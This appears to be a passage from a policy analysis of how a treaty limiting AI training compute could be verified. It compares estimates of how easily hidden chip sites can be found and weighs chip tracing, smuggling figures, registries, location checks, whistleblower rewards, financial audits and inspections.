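MIRI expects governments to find sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents easily and sites of 10,000 fairly easily. It is unsure about sites of 1,000, and thinks finding sites below 100 may become quite difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder at 10,000.

Most of the difference comes from who is searching. MIRI also puts the detection limit for foreign intelligence services at around 10,000 H100-equivalents. For smaller sites, it relies on each government to search its own territory, where it can demand sales records, question technicians and send the police. Scher and colleagues separate this domestic search from the problem of convincing a rival that the search was honest. A domestic search may find chips that a company is hiding, but it does not help if the government itself is hiding them. Koopmanschap and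 Barten do not cover how rivals would check each other's searches.

Even under MIRI's more optimistic estimate, some clusters that must be declared could go undetected, because its draft requires owners to declare anything above 16 H100-equivalents. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, also from MIRI, describes a cluster of 8 as effectively undetectable.

### Accounting for every chip

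If investigators can't identify a site from its building, they can try tracing the chips instead. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

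A chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15 percent of the chips. A government could order the known owners to disclose where the rest are, but outsiders would have to trust those disclosures or visit the sites. The public count is also imprecise. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100-equivalents from its estimate, about 5 percent of the world total, because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The correction was as large as the number of chips Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain missing.

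The accounting would have to be nearly complete to enforce a ceiling on its own. If all 20.2 million chips were H100s, the 16,000 needed to break a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would be 0.08 percent of them, and breaking a lower ceiling would take even fewer. No inventory of millions of objects is that accurate. But the missing chips would be spread among many holders, and a cheater would have to gather enough of them without attracting attention.

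Investigators would need several years of sales records from chipmakers, server manufacturers and distributors. These records work well for finding chips that companies bought openly. Scher and colleagues think they would also give some assurance about governments, since even a classified program probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. International inspectors could check a sample of the records instead of reading them all.

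Sales records can miss large numbers of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and would fill about 5,000 pods of 128. Indictments and news reports account for fewer than 300,000. Epoch AI estimated the rest by assuming that about a quarter of diverted chips come to light, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, so the total is partly a guess. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for investigators to follow.

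Comparing two sets of records revealed some cases. According to press reports, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing 50,000 were smuggled. In another case, a broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation. One vendor said that other buyers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and an order for a pod of 128 would be even smaller.

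Chinese law does not prohibit the sale of these chips, so the smugglers had to evade only foreign authorities. Private smuggling would be harder if China signed a treaty, but these figures are still a fair warning of how many chips a government could collect if it wanted to.

**Chip registries.** If the few makers of advanced chips cooperated, every new chip could be registered at the factory. Companies and most governments would then be unable to get unregistered new chips, because few countries can make such chips themselves. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. If every new chip were registered, governments would have to search for hidden older chips only once, when the treaty took effect.

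The registry also has to remove chips that owners discard, and a cheater could report working chips as broken and keep them. If one hardware failure in ten required a replacement, owners would discard about 350,000 chips a year worldwide. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction.

**Location checks.** A chip can help show where it is by answering a signed message from a computer at a known place. Signals travel through fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 km away. The check could reveal that a company had moved chips to another continent, but not that it had gathered 17 of them in one room. The owner has to keep the chip online, and a chip that stops answering is suspicious, though it may only be broken. A smuggler would struggle to extract the chip's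 secret key, but a government that managed it could make the chip seem to be somewhere else.

### People, money and inspections

Whistleblowers can reveal a site of any size if they know what it is. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets and gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. The commission has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. This approach should work well against companies, whose employees can report them to the authorities and stay in the country. A government is unlikely to pay a fine for its own secret project, so the treaty would need a separate reward fund. Informants and their families would also need an offer of asylum.

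Large networks are much more vulnerable to whistleblowers than single sites. If each person who knows the secret has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a site known to ten people has about a 10 percent chance of exposure that year, while a network known to 300 has a 95 percent chance. MIRI expects that a secret network for training a frontier model would need tens of thousands of small groups of chips, with technicians visiting each one. The risk of exposure strongly deters training a very large model across hidden sites, but it deters a run of 10^24 FLOP much less, because that run needs only a few people and one room.

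Financial investigators would need access to bank, tax and company records. They could look for unexplained chip rentals or hiring, or spending that does not fit its stated purpose. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost over $300 million, which is hard to disguise. A pod of 128 cost about $4 million, an ordinary purchase for a medium-sized business. A government can also pay from a secret budget that foreign investigators never see.

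A challenge inspection can confirm a suspicion about a site, but inspectors must first know where the site is. These inspections are mainly useful against governments, because local police could get a warrant to search a private company. Governments are also best able to obstruct them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no government has ever requested one. Barnett notes that governments may refuse to open military data centers to inspectors, which would leave even an honest government unable to prove that it was complying.

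### When small sites are legal

A treaty that spreads serving across many small buildings makes undeclared sites harder to find. A delivery of 128 H100s to an office building would be suspicious in itself if MIRI's plan gathered most chips into about 2,000 large sites, but routine if the same chips were in 158,000 lawful pods, each in its own building. Inspectors could still check the address against the register, but electricians, landlords and delivery drivers would have no reason to suspect anything.

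Drafters could provide for an online service that tells these people whether the site at a given address is registered. The service would not publish the full list, although anyone who tried enough addresses could reconstruct part of it. Keeping the pods together inside large declared sites, as Scher and Thiergart prefer, would avoid the problem, because chips anywhere else would still stand out.

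Satellite images are of little use in finding small sites, so a treaty that widely allowed such sites would depend on accounting for chips, including those in exempt groups. Otherwise a cheater could buy a thousand sets of 16 H100s, each lawful on its own, and nobody would see that they had the same owner. Under MIRI's draft, governments would only have to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. They would not have to register every chip, partly because MIRI expects few loose chips to remain once owners have declared the larger clusters. That is less likely if small groups are common. Registering every chip would close the gap, but universities and small companies would then have to report each purchase, sale and breakdown, even though inspectors would never visit them.
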